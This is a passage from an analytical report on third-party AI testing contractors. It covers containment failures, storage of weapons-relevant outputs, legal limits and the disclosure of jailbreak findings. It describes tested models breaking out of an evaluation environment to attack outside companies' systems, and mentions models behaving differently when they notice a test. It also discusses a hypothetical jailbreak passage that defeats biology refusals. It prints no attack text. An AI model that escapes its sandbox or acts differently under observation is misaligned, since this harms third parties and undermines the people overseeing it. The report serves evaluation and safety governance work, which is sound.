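In the same account, Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with its partner and calls it a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. These explanations differ slightly. A misunderstanding suggests the companies had different ideas of how the environment should work, while a misconfiguration suggests they agreed and somebody set it up wrongly. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but it also plans to document each test's set-up with its customers to prevent misunderstandings. The agreement and the set-up documents could show which explanation is right, but neither company has published them.

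Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional name, so it was in the best position to find both faults. Anthropic's prompt said there was no internet access and did not state the scope. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the network, watched the logs or read the transcripts more thoroughly. Neither noticed for about six months, and deadlines may have contributed. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time for checks when a single run can take more than a day.

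Anthropic promised to approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It presents this as part of a blameless review, in which engineers look for causes instead of people to blame. That is a sensible way to get faults fixed, and Anthropic has since set security requirements for its testing partners. But the promise is not an admission of liability, and it leaves open who will compensate the companies whose systems the models entered.

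Some security specialists have criticized Irregular's own account. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Zack Korman, chief executive of the security company Embroidery, calling it "full of excuses". That is harsh, but parts of the account do play down what happened. Irregular says it has no evidence that a customer's systems were breached, but its customers are the AI developers, not the companies that the models attacked. It also says that the main incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was easy to break into, but Anthropic's later experiments found large differences between models in how readily they continued.

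Irregular's remedies are more convincing than its explanation. The company says it has disabled the affected test, reviewed the logs and added safeguards. It is also expanding manual review and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It promised a white paper on best practice, including standards for internet access, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper did not appear to have come out by early November 2026, so outsiders have only the companies' statements as evidence for most of these changes.

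METR's independent review had not appeared by then either. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an initial eight-week agreement with METR, which they can extend. On 5 November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. AISI also intends to have METR review its case.

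The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks such an investigation should answer, covering the conditions, the safeguards in place, the agent's reasoning and whether its training explains the behaviour. Anthropic is giving METR access to its transcripts and staff, but its description of the agreement does not mention Irregular's records or employees. Without access to those, METR may learn much more about why the models attacked than about why the connection was open.

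### How much realism is worth

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Without it, a test could understate what a model can do, and the developer might release the model with safeguards too weak to protect the public. This is a serious argument, and AISI connected its agents to the internet for similar reasons.

AISI wanted the agents to download tools, but that does not require open internet access. A contractor can copy the tools into the environment beforehand or allow connections only to an approved list of sites. The American agencies recommend such a list, with the traffic passing through a monitored gateway. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It says it had once judged open access an acceptable risk for this kind of test and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models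 improved. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing at the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test designs.

Restricting a model's access can limit what testers learn. A model limited to an approved list cannot look up a newly published flaw or use a service the testers never thought of, and they want to learn about such surprises. A sealed environment may also look artificial, for example if its addresses end in ".test", and models sometimes behave differently when they notice a test.

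A gateway does not guarantee containment either. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in a server that handled software downloads for the isolated environment. The contractor has to treat the gateway as a likely target and test it accordingly.

For most tests, a sealed environment with the tools already inside is better than open access. Contractors could keep open access for a small, separate set of runs that a person watches throughout. Watching 50 runs of 20 hours each would take 1,000 hours of staff time, which is expensive but possible. Watching 10,000 would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working full-time for a year. A contractor that wants thousands of runs therefore has to rely on technical barriers, and should give up some realism to make them strong.

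## Storing weapons-relevant outputs

The transcripts a contractor keeps can be dangerous even when the test itself stays inside its environment. Suppose a tester asks a helpful-only model about a laboratory procedure that could help someone grow a harmful virus, and the model answers in detail. Before anyone deletes that answer, it may reach a screening program, a grader's laptop, several backups and another company's AI service. The contractor has to protect every copy, including unintended ones.

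### Generation

When a model first gives a weapons-relevant answer, the tester and anyone with access to the contractor's test server can see it. The developer may also have a copy, unless it has agreed to zero data retention. Other copies are made automatically. The test software writes each exchange to a log, an error-reporting tool may send the text of a failed request to the tool's supplier, and a nightly backup copies the whole disk. If the tester pastes the answer into a chat channel to ask a colleague about it, the chat provider also has a copy.

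Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers have policies for storing, sending and retaining transcripts. They also suggest data-loss prevention tools, which block or flag attempts to move sensitive files. These tools are good at spotting data with a fixed format, such as credit-card numbers, but a dangerous protocol looks much like other biology text. It is simpler to make the test software write to one encrypted folder and to switch off every other log. To check that this works, the contractor can ask the model to repeat an invented word and then search all its own systems for that word. If the word turns up outside the folder, real answers would have ended up there too.

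### Screening and sorting

The contractor then has to decide how dangerous each answer is. A test can produce tens of thousands of answers, so a program usually does the initial sorting. That program should run on the contractor's own machines, where only the staff who maintain it can see the text.

An answer's subject is a poor guide to its hazard, since even a school lesson on how viruses enter cells is about virology. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it trained filters for its released models, and it sorted uses into prohibited, clearly acceptable, and a middle group that may be acceptable but is relevant to weapons. The filters are not meant to block single, widely available facts, such as a chemical formula. Experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would contribute mostly through repeated help with long processes that often fail. A reasonable test for a stored answer is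 therefore whether it would get someone past a step where they would probably have failed without it.

#### The BioTIER sets

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), mainly at SecureBio, offer a more detailed scheme for biology in *BioTIER*. They built BioTIER to measure whether AI models refuse dangerous questions while still answering harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions, and each question passed three rounds of expert review. The questions fall into three sets.

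| Set | Questions | What it covers | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of topics that could contribute to mass harm, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens | No general users; only specially vetted researchers who are checking safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research methods with legitimate uses and a notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work |
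| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions that come close to a dangerous topic | Everyone |

The first two sets make up the refusal set. SecureBio uses it, along with advice from academics, civil society and governments, to decide what to withhold from its reports. A contractor could use the same sets to decide where to store answers. Answers to the first set would go into a store that only two or three named people can open, answers to the second would be available to the project team, and the rest would go into ordinary storage.

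BioTIER is an imperfect fit because it sorts questions, and a contractor has to store answers. If the model refuses a question from the first set, its output is harmless, although the question may still be sensitive. SecureBio gives the questions only to developers and verified researchers who ask for them. A harmless question can also get a dangerous answer, especially from a helpful-only model. A contractor can therefore use the question's set to decide where to store an answer at first, but someone has to read the answer before moving it anywhere less secure. BioTIER also covers only biology so far, though SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions plans to add chemical, radiological and nuclear topics.

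#### Harmless pieces

If twelve transcripts each explain one step of a long procedure, none would be much use alone, but a folder with all twelve would serve as a manual. American classification rules address this problem by letting officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something the separate items do not.

A contractor should rate the hazard of whole folders as well as single files, and store the steps of one procedure separately, much as it would divide them among graders. BioTIER is little help here because it puts questions to the model one at a time, with no follow-up, so it does not measure what someone could assemble over a long conversation.

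#### How much a good screen misses

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 transcripts, 2% are hazardous. The screening program misses 5% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Restricted store | Ordinary storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 484 | 9,516 | 10,000 |

About 61% of the transcripts in the restricted store are harmless. A specialist could reduce this problem by reading all 484 and releasing most of them. The ten hazardous transcripts in ordinary storage are a bigger problem because nobody knows which they are. Reading 100 randomly chosen transcripts from ordinary storage gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and reading 1,000 gives about a 67% chance.

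Ordinary storage has to be secure enough to hold a hazardous transcript. It should be encrypted and open only to named staff, with no copies on laptops and no connection to outside services. The restricted store adds limits, such as fewer readers and a second person's approval to open a file. Encrypting 9,506 harmless files takes very little effort. Most of the extra work comes from making people request access, and only the restricted store requires many such requests.

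A second screening program would help less than a simple calculation implies, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first program's, and the contractor restricted anything that either one flagged, the expected number of missed transcripts would fall from 10 to 0.5, while the number of harmless transcripts in the restricted store would rise from 294 to about 579. But Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and found one high-risk theme on which most of them answered every question. Even the four most cautious models wrongly answered many of the questions in it. The paper does not name the theme, since doing so would tell attackers where to look. Refusing a question is a different task from screening an answer, but two programs built on such models could easily miss the same transcripts.

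The 5% and 3% may also be optimistic. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each combining a model with supporting software, on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a biological hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, so every agent let through more than a third of the hidden hazards.

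In a test that puts dangerous questions to a helpful-only model, half the answers might be hazardous, so the same screen would leave 250 of them in ordinary storage. The contractor should restrict every transcript from such a test from the start and release each one only after a person has cleared it.

### Grading

Next, someone has to judge whether the model's answer is right. If that person is a freelance virologist working at home, copies can end up in her email, downloads folder and printer's memory. The contractor can avoid most of these copies by keeping the answer on its own server and having her read it in a browser, with downloading and printing switched off.

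AI graders are cheaper but can spread dangerous answers further. Marshall and colleagues put each of the 398 refusal-set questions to each of the 52 models ten times, for a total of 206,960 attempts. When the developer's filters did not stop the answer, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the model had refused. The three agreed about 96% of the time, so the method seems reliable for that purpose, but it can send one dangerous answer to three more companies.

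In that study, the answers came from publicly available models. With a pre-release model, sending outputs to a rival developer's service would probably break the testing agreement, and it might trigger the rival's misuse filters and get the contractor's account suspended. The contractor can instead grade the outputs with an open model run on its own machines. It could also use one of the developer's models under zero data retention, but then the grader and the tested model would come from the same developer.

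#### Why correct answers are worse

The three graders checked only whether an answer contained what the user had asked for. Marshall and colleagues distinguish a model that gives slightly incorrect information from one that gives accurate guidance someone could act on. A person who follows a faulty protocol loses time and materials, and may never find the mistake.

A contractor's transcripts are worth securing even though dangerous answers may be easy to get elsewhere, because an expert has marked the contractor's answers, which makes them more valuable. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model that anyone can download, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 refusal-set questions, but many of those answers could be wrong, and an amateur has no easy way to tell which.

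Experts' marks on a model's answers are hazardous in themselves because they show which answers are correct. A wrong answer with an expert's note explaining how to fix it could be more dangerous than anything the model wrote. The contractor should store marks and comments apart from the answers, label both with random numbers, and let only one or two people hold the list that matches them. A thief who copies the answers then has thousands of pages of unknown quality.

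### Storage and the law

The graded answer is stored on a server, where the people on the access list can read it. The server's administrators can also read it unless the contractor alone holds the encryption key. A cloud provider may copy it to a data centre in another country to protect against hardware failure. For some information, the law may restrict such copying even if the testing agreement permits it.

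#### Restricted Data

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition contains no condition about who wrote the data or how they obtained it.

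The best-known dispute over whether the US government can treat a private person's own work as secret came in 1979, when the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided the question.

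No court appears to have decided whether a model's design for a bomb that would not work counts as "data" about atomic weapons, or how the law treats an output that combines several declassified documents into something the government never declassified. The contractor can't easily resolve these questions, because much of the official guidance on what is secret is itself secret.

A Department of Energy booklet helps government reviewers recognise possible Restricted Data by listing key words, sites and early names from the nuclear programme. A testing contractor could use these lists as a crude first filter. The department's own contractors have a set procedure for doubtful cases. For example, a clause in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, the agreement for running a national physics laboratory, requires the laboratory to have a government classifier review information that seems sensitive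 but does not appear in the official guidance. A private testing contractor normally has no such clause, so it should agree on a government contact before it starts, because emailing a suspicious answer to others for advice would create more copies.

If a model's answer turns out to be Secret Restricted Data, the contractor can't keep it on an ordinary commercial cloud service. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) announced in June that it had worked with Amazon Web Services to set up the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation to process such data. The environment connects the agency's own laboratories and plants.

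#### Export controls

Two sets of American export rules may apply to unclassified outputs. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, cover technical data for military items, including information required to design, make or operate them. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technology for civilian items with military uses, including certain pathogens and laboratory equipment. Both generally exclude information that is already public.

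Under both sets of rules, releasing controlled data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department calls this a "deemed export". Showing a controlled answer to a French researcher on a screen in Boston could therefore require a licence, depending on the data and the country. Permanent residents and people with refugee status do not count as foreign for this purpose.

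Both sets of rules allow a company to send or store unclassified data abroad without counting it as an export, provided that the data stays end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard and is kept out of certain countries. Giving a foreign colleague the key would be a release.

It is unsettled how far export rules apply to model outputs. A model may build an answer entirely from published papers, which are exempt. One could argue that the answer only rearranges published information, or that knowing how to combine the papers is unpublished know-how of the kind the rules exist to control. An incorrect protocol is even harder to classify, since it can hardly be "required" to make anything. If a developer in California runs a model for a tester in London, it is also unclear which of them has exported the answer. SecureBio follows lawyers' advice on export rules, which is sensible for any contractor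 that works with weapons-relevant outputs or employs people from several countries.

In June 2026, the US government restricted foreigners' access to two whole models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through what Gizmodo calls an "export control directive". The order applied to destinations worldwide and to all foreign nationals, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to comply, though it did not think the government's concern justified the step, according to an Associated Press report in NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*.

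That order was about using a model, so it does not settle the status of stored transcripts. It does show that a rule based on nationality can arrive suddenly. A contractor that already knows which of its staff are foreign nationals and which files each can open might be able to comply with one without closing a whole project.

#### How the nuclear tests avoided the problem

Anthropic left its nuclear testing to NNSA, which began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top-secret environment. People who already had access to the secrets could judge the answers in a place approved for such material, and the transcripts presumably stayed there.

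The two organisations then wanted a classifier, a program that would spot worrying nuclear conversations among Claude's ordinary users. NNSA couldn't hand over classified examples, and Anthropic couldn't hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they got round this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude models in a secure environment.
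2. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, using examples from NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
5. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

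The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the test prompts must therefore have been harmful, since the 5.2% of them it missed account for all the errors (3.8% of the total). Real conversations are overwhelmingly harmless, so the false-alarm rate matters a great deal, but the test had few harmless prompts to measure it. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

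Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that Anthropic had started running the classifier on a limited amount of traffic. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. Anthropic identified them as harmless after a second tool reviewed several flagged conversations together.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is a fair challenge to claims that the classifier prevents anyone from building a bomb, but a less convincing objection to the testing. In the *Progressive* case, the government claimed secrecy for an article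 reportedly based on public sources, so a model trained without access to secrets might still come close to one, and only someone who knows the secrets can tell whether it has.

The arrangement also depends on good relations between the developer and the government. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March 2026 that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out, and that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Neither side appears to have announced what happened to the nuclear tests. If such a partnership ended, the developer could be unable to test its next model or re-examine the results for the last one.

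### Reuse

The contractor may want to reuse a stored answer to compare it with the next model's answer, train a screening program or show a new grader. Each use gives more people access and creates another copy, and the testing agreement may not permit the reuse. An artificial example is often good enough, as it was for the nuclear classifier. A new grader can learn the marking scheme from a protocol for a harmless organism.

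When the real text has to be used again, the contractor can make it easier to trace. SecureBio adds "canary strings" to its tests, unusual sequences of characters that it can later search for in public text. A contractor could put a different string in each copy of a transcript to identify which copy a leaked file came from. This works for careless leaks, but not if a thief retypes the useful paragraph without the string.

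### Destroying or keeping the transcript

Deleting a file usually leaves its backups in place. The contractor can encrypt each project with a separate key and destroy the key when the project ends, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on old backup disks. Destroying the key does not affect pages that graders printed or answers sent to an outside AI service, so the contractor also needs a list of everywhere the text has gone and written confirmation of deletion from each recipient.

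The case for destroying transcripts early is that a contractor can't leak what it no longer has. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes its stored transcripts. The chance of such a breach is about 1% over six months and 9.6% over five years (1 − 0.98^5). A biology protocol leaked after five years may do nearly as much harm as one leaked today, because the biology stays the same.

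The argument for keeping weapons-relevant outputs is that people often realize only much later what they need to know. Anthropic searched for the incidents at Irregular about six months after the first one. A 90-day deletion rule would have destroyed the records of the run with the first incident by early May.

Repeating a test is a poor substitute for keeping the original record, because the tested system may have changed. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026, only weeks after first testing them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 percentage points. Pre-release models are even harder to retest, because the developer may never run that exact version again.

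How long a contractor keeps a record should depend on what it contains. The contractor can keep the question number, score, model version and settings for years, since these are mostly what an auditor needs. Hazardous biology or chemistry answers contain the text a weapon-maker needs, so the contractor can destroy them soon after the model's release, once the developer has had a set time, perhaps 90 days, to dispute the results.

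Before destroying its copy of the text, the contractor can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. If the developer keeps its own copy, a later investigator can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. The developer could still discard a file that reflects badly on it, so disputed answers should still be held in escrow.

Cyber tests need a different rule because the commands that make a transcript dangerous are also the evidence of what the model did. A working attack usually becomes much less useful once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. The contractor can reasonably keep those transcripts in the restricted store for a year or more, and should check that nobody is still investigating the runs before destroying them.

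## Deciding who is told and what is published

A contractor that has safely stored a dangerous transcript still has to decide who should know about it. Suppose that two weeks before a model's release, a tester writes an opening passage that gets the model to answer dangerous biology questions. The model refuses 95 of 100 such questions without the passage and only 8 with it. The developer has already announced that this model will have its strongest safeguards yet, so the finding is embarrassing for the developer as well as hazardous.

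### Telling the developer

The contractor should tell the developer first, because only the developer can repair the safeguard or delay the release. Hurel and colleagues propose a contract term requiring testers to disclose "dual-use" capabilities, those with both legitimate and harmful uses, within an agreed number of hours of discovering them.

That deadline might not cover the opening passage, because Hurel and colleagues list ways past a safeguard separately, as jailbreaks. For jailbreaks, they recommend responsible-disclosure agreements but don't mention a time limit. A passage that works on most biology questions lets a user get whatever weapons information the model can produce, so an agreement should set the same deadline for both kinds of finding.

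The parties also have to decide when a finding counts as discovered. A tester can confirm a bypass quickly, for example by getting the model to answer three different dangerous questions in a row. A model that normally answers 5% of such questions would do this by chance about once in 8,000 tries (0.05^3). A dangerous capability takes longer to confirm, because a virologist may need days to judge whether a protocol would work. A contractor that waits for that judgment will miss any deadline measured in hours.

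A better rule would require a short warning within, say, 24 hours of a credible sign, with the evidence to follow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that incident reports to governments will be premature and unreliable if the deadline assumes that the analysis is already finished.

The contractor should send the warning to a named person through an encrypted channel, since hundreds of employees may be able to read a support inbox. The developer will want examples, which may conflict with a contractor's policy of keeping its tests private. SecureBio, for instance, gives developers only overall scores on its private tests so that they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. A contractor with the same policy can write new questions to use as examples.

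Hurel and colleagues don't specify how the developer must respond to a warning. The agreement should require the developer to acknowledge the warning and to explain, before release, what it has done about the problem. Without an answer, the contractor can't tell whether it needs to take the problem to anyone else.

### Telling a government

Developers already have ways to talk to governments about such findings. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) said that many leading developers have voluntary channels with the US government, including with CAISI. Sometimes the government itself also tests the model. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on biology tests by SecureBio and by CAISI.

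Contractors do not appear to have an equivalent channel. California's SB 53 lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, but the law's definition mostly concerns actual harm or loss of control, so a weakness found in a test would not normally qualify.

A confidentiality agreement may also forbid the contractor from contacting a government. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the contractor creates or discovers by using them. The contractor may not disclose this without written approval. One excerpt makes an exception for disclosures required by law or court order, but the contractor must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The exception doesn't cover a voluntary warning to CAISI or the UK's AISI, so under these terms the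 contractor would need OpenAI's permission to send one. The excerpts are illustrative, and individual agreements may be less strict.

American trade-secret law grants immunity for confidential reports only if they concern suspected violations of law, and weak safeguards may not violate any. Weak safeguards might violate California law if releasing the model would break the developer's published safety framework. Even then, the immunity covers trade-secret claims, and the developer might still sue for breach of contract.

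The parties can avoid this uncertainty by naming a government body in the agreement and stating when the contractor may contact it. For example, the agreement could allow contact if the developer has not replied within five working days or intends to release the model without a fix.

Telling a government also risks a leak. Meserole asked for clearer rules on when sensitive information that companies volunteer to an agency may become public. The contractor should therefore describe the problem first and send the passage itself only after the agency has explained how it will protect the text.

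### Warning other developers

The passage may also work on other companies' models, since developers build and train them in similar ways. In 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used freely available models to find strings of characters that got past safeguards. The same strings sometimes worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

Testing the passage on another model to check for this can itself break the agreement. Trying it on a rival's model puts it on the rival's servers. Under one of OpenAI's excerpts, the contractor may use confidential information only to perform its work for OpenAI, so even a trial on an open model on the contractor's own machines could be a breach. The passage is covered even though the contractor's employee invented it, because the definition of confidential information includes the contractor's work product.

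#### The Forum's channel

The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for this kind of warning. A voluntary agreement from March 2025 lets its members share information about flaws in models and safeguards, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks.

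A contractor cannot use this channel directly. So far, the Forum has piloted it only among its six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. The Forum plans to add participants, starting with other leading AI companies, and is considering further channels with governments and others.

The developer would therefore have to pass on the warning, telling its competitors about a weakness in its own model two weeks before launch. The Forum's rules reduce the risk to the developer somewhat, because recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or tests. But sharing remains voluntary. A developer might also hesitate for legal reasons, and Meserole wants clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control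 law.

Other forums are even less suitable. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has set up a working group to make biological tests of AI models comparable. The group's papers may draw only on public information and high-level discussion without operational detail, and they go through review before they circulate. Those rules are sensible for comparing methods, but they would exclude the passage.

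#### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a better arrangement. The CERT Coordination Center, also at Carnegie Mellon, takes reports of flaws that affect several manufacturers, warns them all privately, and normally publishes after 45 days. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreeing on similar protocols for AI testing.

A fixed publication date would be harder to justify for AI models than for ordinary software. Users can install a fix for a software flaw, but an AI developer may only be able to make a bypass less reliable, and nobody can repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A coordinator could still warn every affected developer on a fixed schedule, and later describe the weakness publicly without ever releasing the passage that exploits it.

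For now, a contractor might try to find the problem again without using what it knows. One of OpenAI's excerpts exempts information that the contractor's staff develop independently, provided they had no access to the confidential information. Separate staff could attack the public models from scratch and warn the companies concerned if they found a similar passage. But a contractor with a dozen employees may have no one suitable who hasn't seen the confidential information, and the exemption would no longer apply if a colleague hinted at where to look. It would be simpler to agree that after 30 days the contractor may privately warn other developers about the technique without naming the model it tested.

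### Publishing

Waiting for the model's release removes only some of the restrictions on publication. One of OpenAI's excerpts exempts research results from confidentiality if they were obtained from a version that the public can use. Results from a helpful-only version, or from an earlier snapshot that is never released, remain confidential. The same excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people may still be using the model.

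Under its published rules, SecureBio withholds hazardous material and protected intellectual property. It shows developers its report in advance so that they can mark confidential business information for redaction, but they may not remove results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where it considers publication appropriate, it issues a report or a shorter statement alongside the developer's account, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

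Under these rules, a report on the opening passage could give the two refusal rates and withhold the passage. SecureBio could truthfully add that the missing text doesn't change the conclusion.

It is less clear what would happen if the developer objected to the whole report. OpenAI reviews contractors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its excerpts require written approval. A developer with that power can withhold approval instead of redacting an unfavourable result. SecureBio has published several reports on OpenAI's models, so the two have evidently found a way to work together. But its agreements are not public, so outsiders don't know whether it could publish against OpenAI's wishes.

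#### AEF-1 and STREAM

SecureBio presents most of these rules as its way of meeting AEF-1, the contractors' own standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a different kind of standard, for how a developer's public report should describe chemical and biological tests. The group that drafted it included staff of SecureBio and METR and took advice from 23 outside experts. Readers score a report on 28 criteria, giving one point, half a point or nothing for each.

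| | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A contractor's whole assessment, including its funding and independence | The reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) in a single document |
| Model and access | The configurations tested and the period of access | The exact version, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to get the best performance |
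| Results | The tests run, their settings and the scores | Scores with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and a comparison with people or another suitable reference point |
| Interpretation | How any lack of access is likely to affect the judgement of risk | Which results would show that a capability is present or absent, what would disprove the conclusion, and any notable disagreements |
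| Hazardous details | The contractor withholds them and states whether this affects its conclusions | The developer may omit them if it gives them to an independent party, whose statement appears in the report |

The two standards guard against different failures. A contractor could meet SecureBio's version of AEF-1 while giving scores with no margin of error, an omission that a check against STREAM would catch. Because STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, a developer could score well on it even after controlling every word of the contractor's analysis. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet STREAM even if the tests behind it are badly flawed.

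STREAM has a stricter rule on redaction than SecureBio because it involves an outsider. SecureBio decides for itself whether its redactions matter, and readers have to trust its judgment. STREAM also shows how to redact text so that readers can see how much is missing. In its sample question and answer, labels replace the pathogen, the genetic change and four steps of the protocol. The sample also includes an estimate of the steps' length, 600 words, and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test. However, the labels still reveal that the pathogen is a virus.

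*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which risks it addresses. This helps readers interpret a score, but a precise description of a biological risk can also draw an attacker's attention to it. A contractor can name the general danger, such as a model helping amateurs with laboratory work, without identifying the step where the model helps most.

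#### A report on GPT-5.5

SecureBio's 2026 report on GPT-5.5 describes its access to the model well by the standards of both AEF-1 and STREAM. AEF-1 calls for the configurations and the dates, and STREAM for the version and the active safeguards. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, with the API's biological filters switched off. Switching off a filter does not remove a model's refusal training, so readers need to know about both.

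Those dates include only six weekdays, less than a third of the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues assume for black-box testing. Under its own rules, SecureBio should explain how any shortage of access affected its judgement. It does distinguish between stronger and weaker evidence. On tests of knowledge, the model was among the best SecureBio had measured and beat all the expert human scores. SecureBio calls the model's performance strong but less conclusive on tests in which it carried out tasks.

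STREAM's requirements are most demanding for the comparison with experts. For full marks, a report must itself explain who the experts were, how the testers recruited them, and how the experts' test differed from the model's, since STREAM gives no credit for details published elsewhere. To get full marks for its system card, OpenAI would have to include those details there even if SecureBio had already published them.

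STREAM covers only part of a typical assessment. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes both benchmarks and manual, open-ended exploration of the model, which is also how a tester might find the opening passage. McCaslin and colleagues don't consider the first version of STREAM sufficient for that kind of exploration. SecureBio's report also discloses that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but SecureBio kept control of the method, which is relevant to AEF-1.

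Scoring published reports also cannot reveal whether a developer prevented another report from appearing.

### Who should decide what stays secret

Keeping the opening passage secret protects the public from people who would use it. The developer can give the same reason for withholding the refusal rates, though doing so mainly protects the developer from criticism. It could argue that merely revealing that a bypass exists would encourage attackers to look for one, and it might be right. Readers cannot judge that claim without seeing the material, so what is published depends heavily on who decides.

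#### The developer

The developer knows things the contractor doesn't, such as whether a fix is nearly ready and which details are commercially valuable. It can also compare the finding with other attacks on its models. Developer review does not always prevent publication. OpenAI, for example, has approved the publication of work by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular.

Those published reports are weak evidence that the review is fair, because outsiders can't tell how many others were never published. OpenAI's excerpts also show that the terms of the agreement are confidential, so a contractor might not be free to explain why it had published nothing.

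The opening passage gives the developer a strong reason to withhold everything until after launch. The developer might honestly believe this protected the public, but customers would be relying on an announcement about safeguards that the developer knew was misleading.

#### The contractor

A contractor has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring a contractor only partly solves that problem if the developer decides which of the contractor's results to publish.

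But contractors have interests too. One that hopes for more work may soften its conclusions, and one that wants attention may exaggerate them. A contractor can also misjudge a hazard, and nobody can take back a published passage. If five contractors find the same passage and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is about 41% (1 − 0.9^5).

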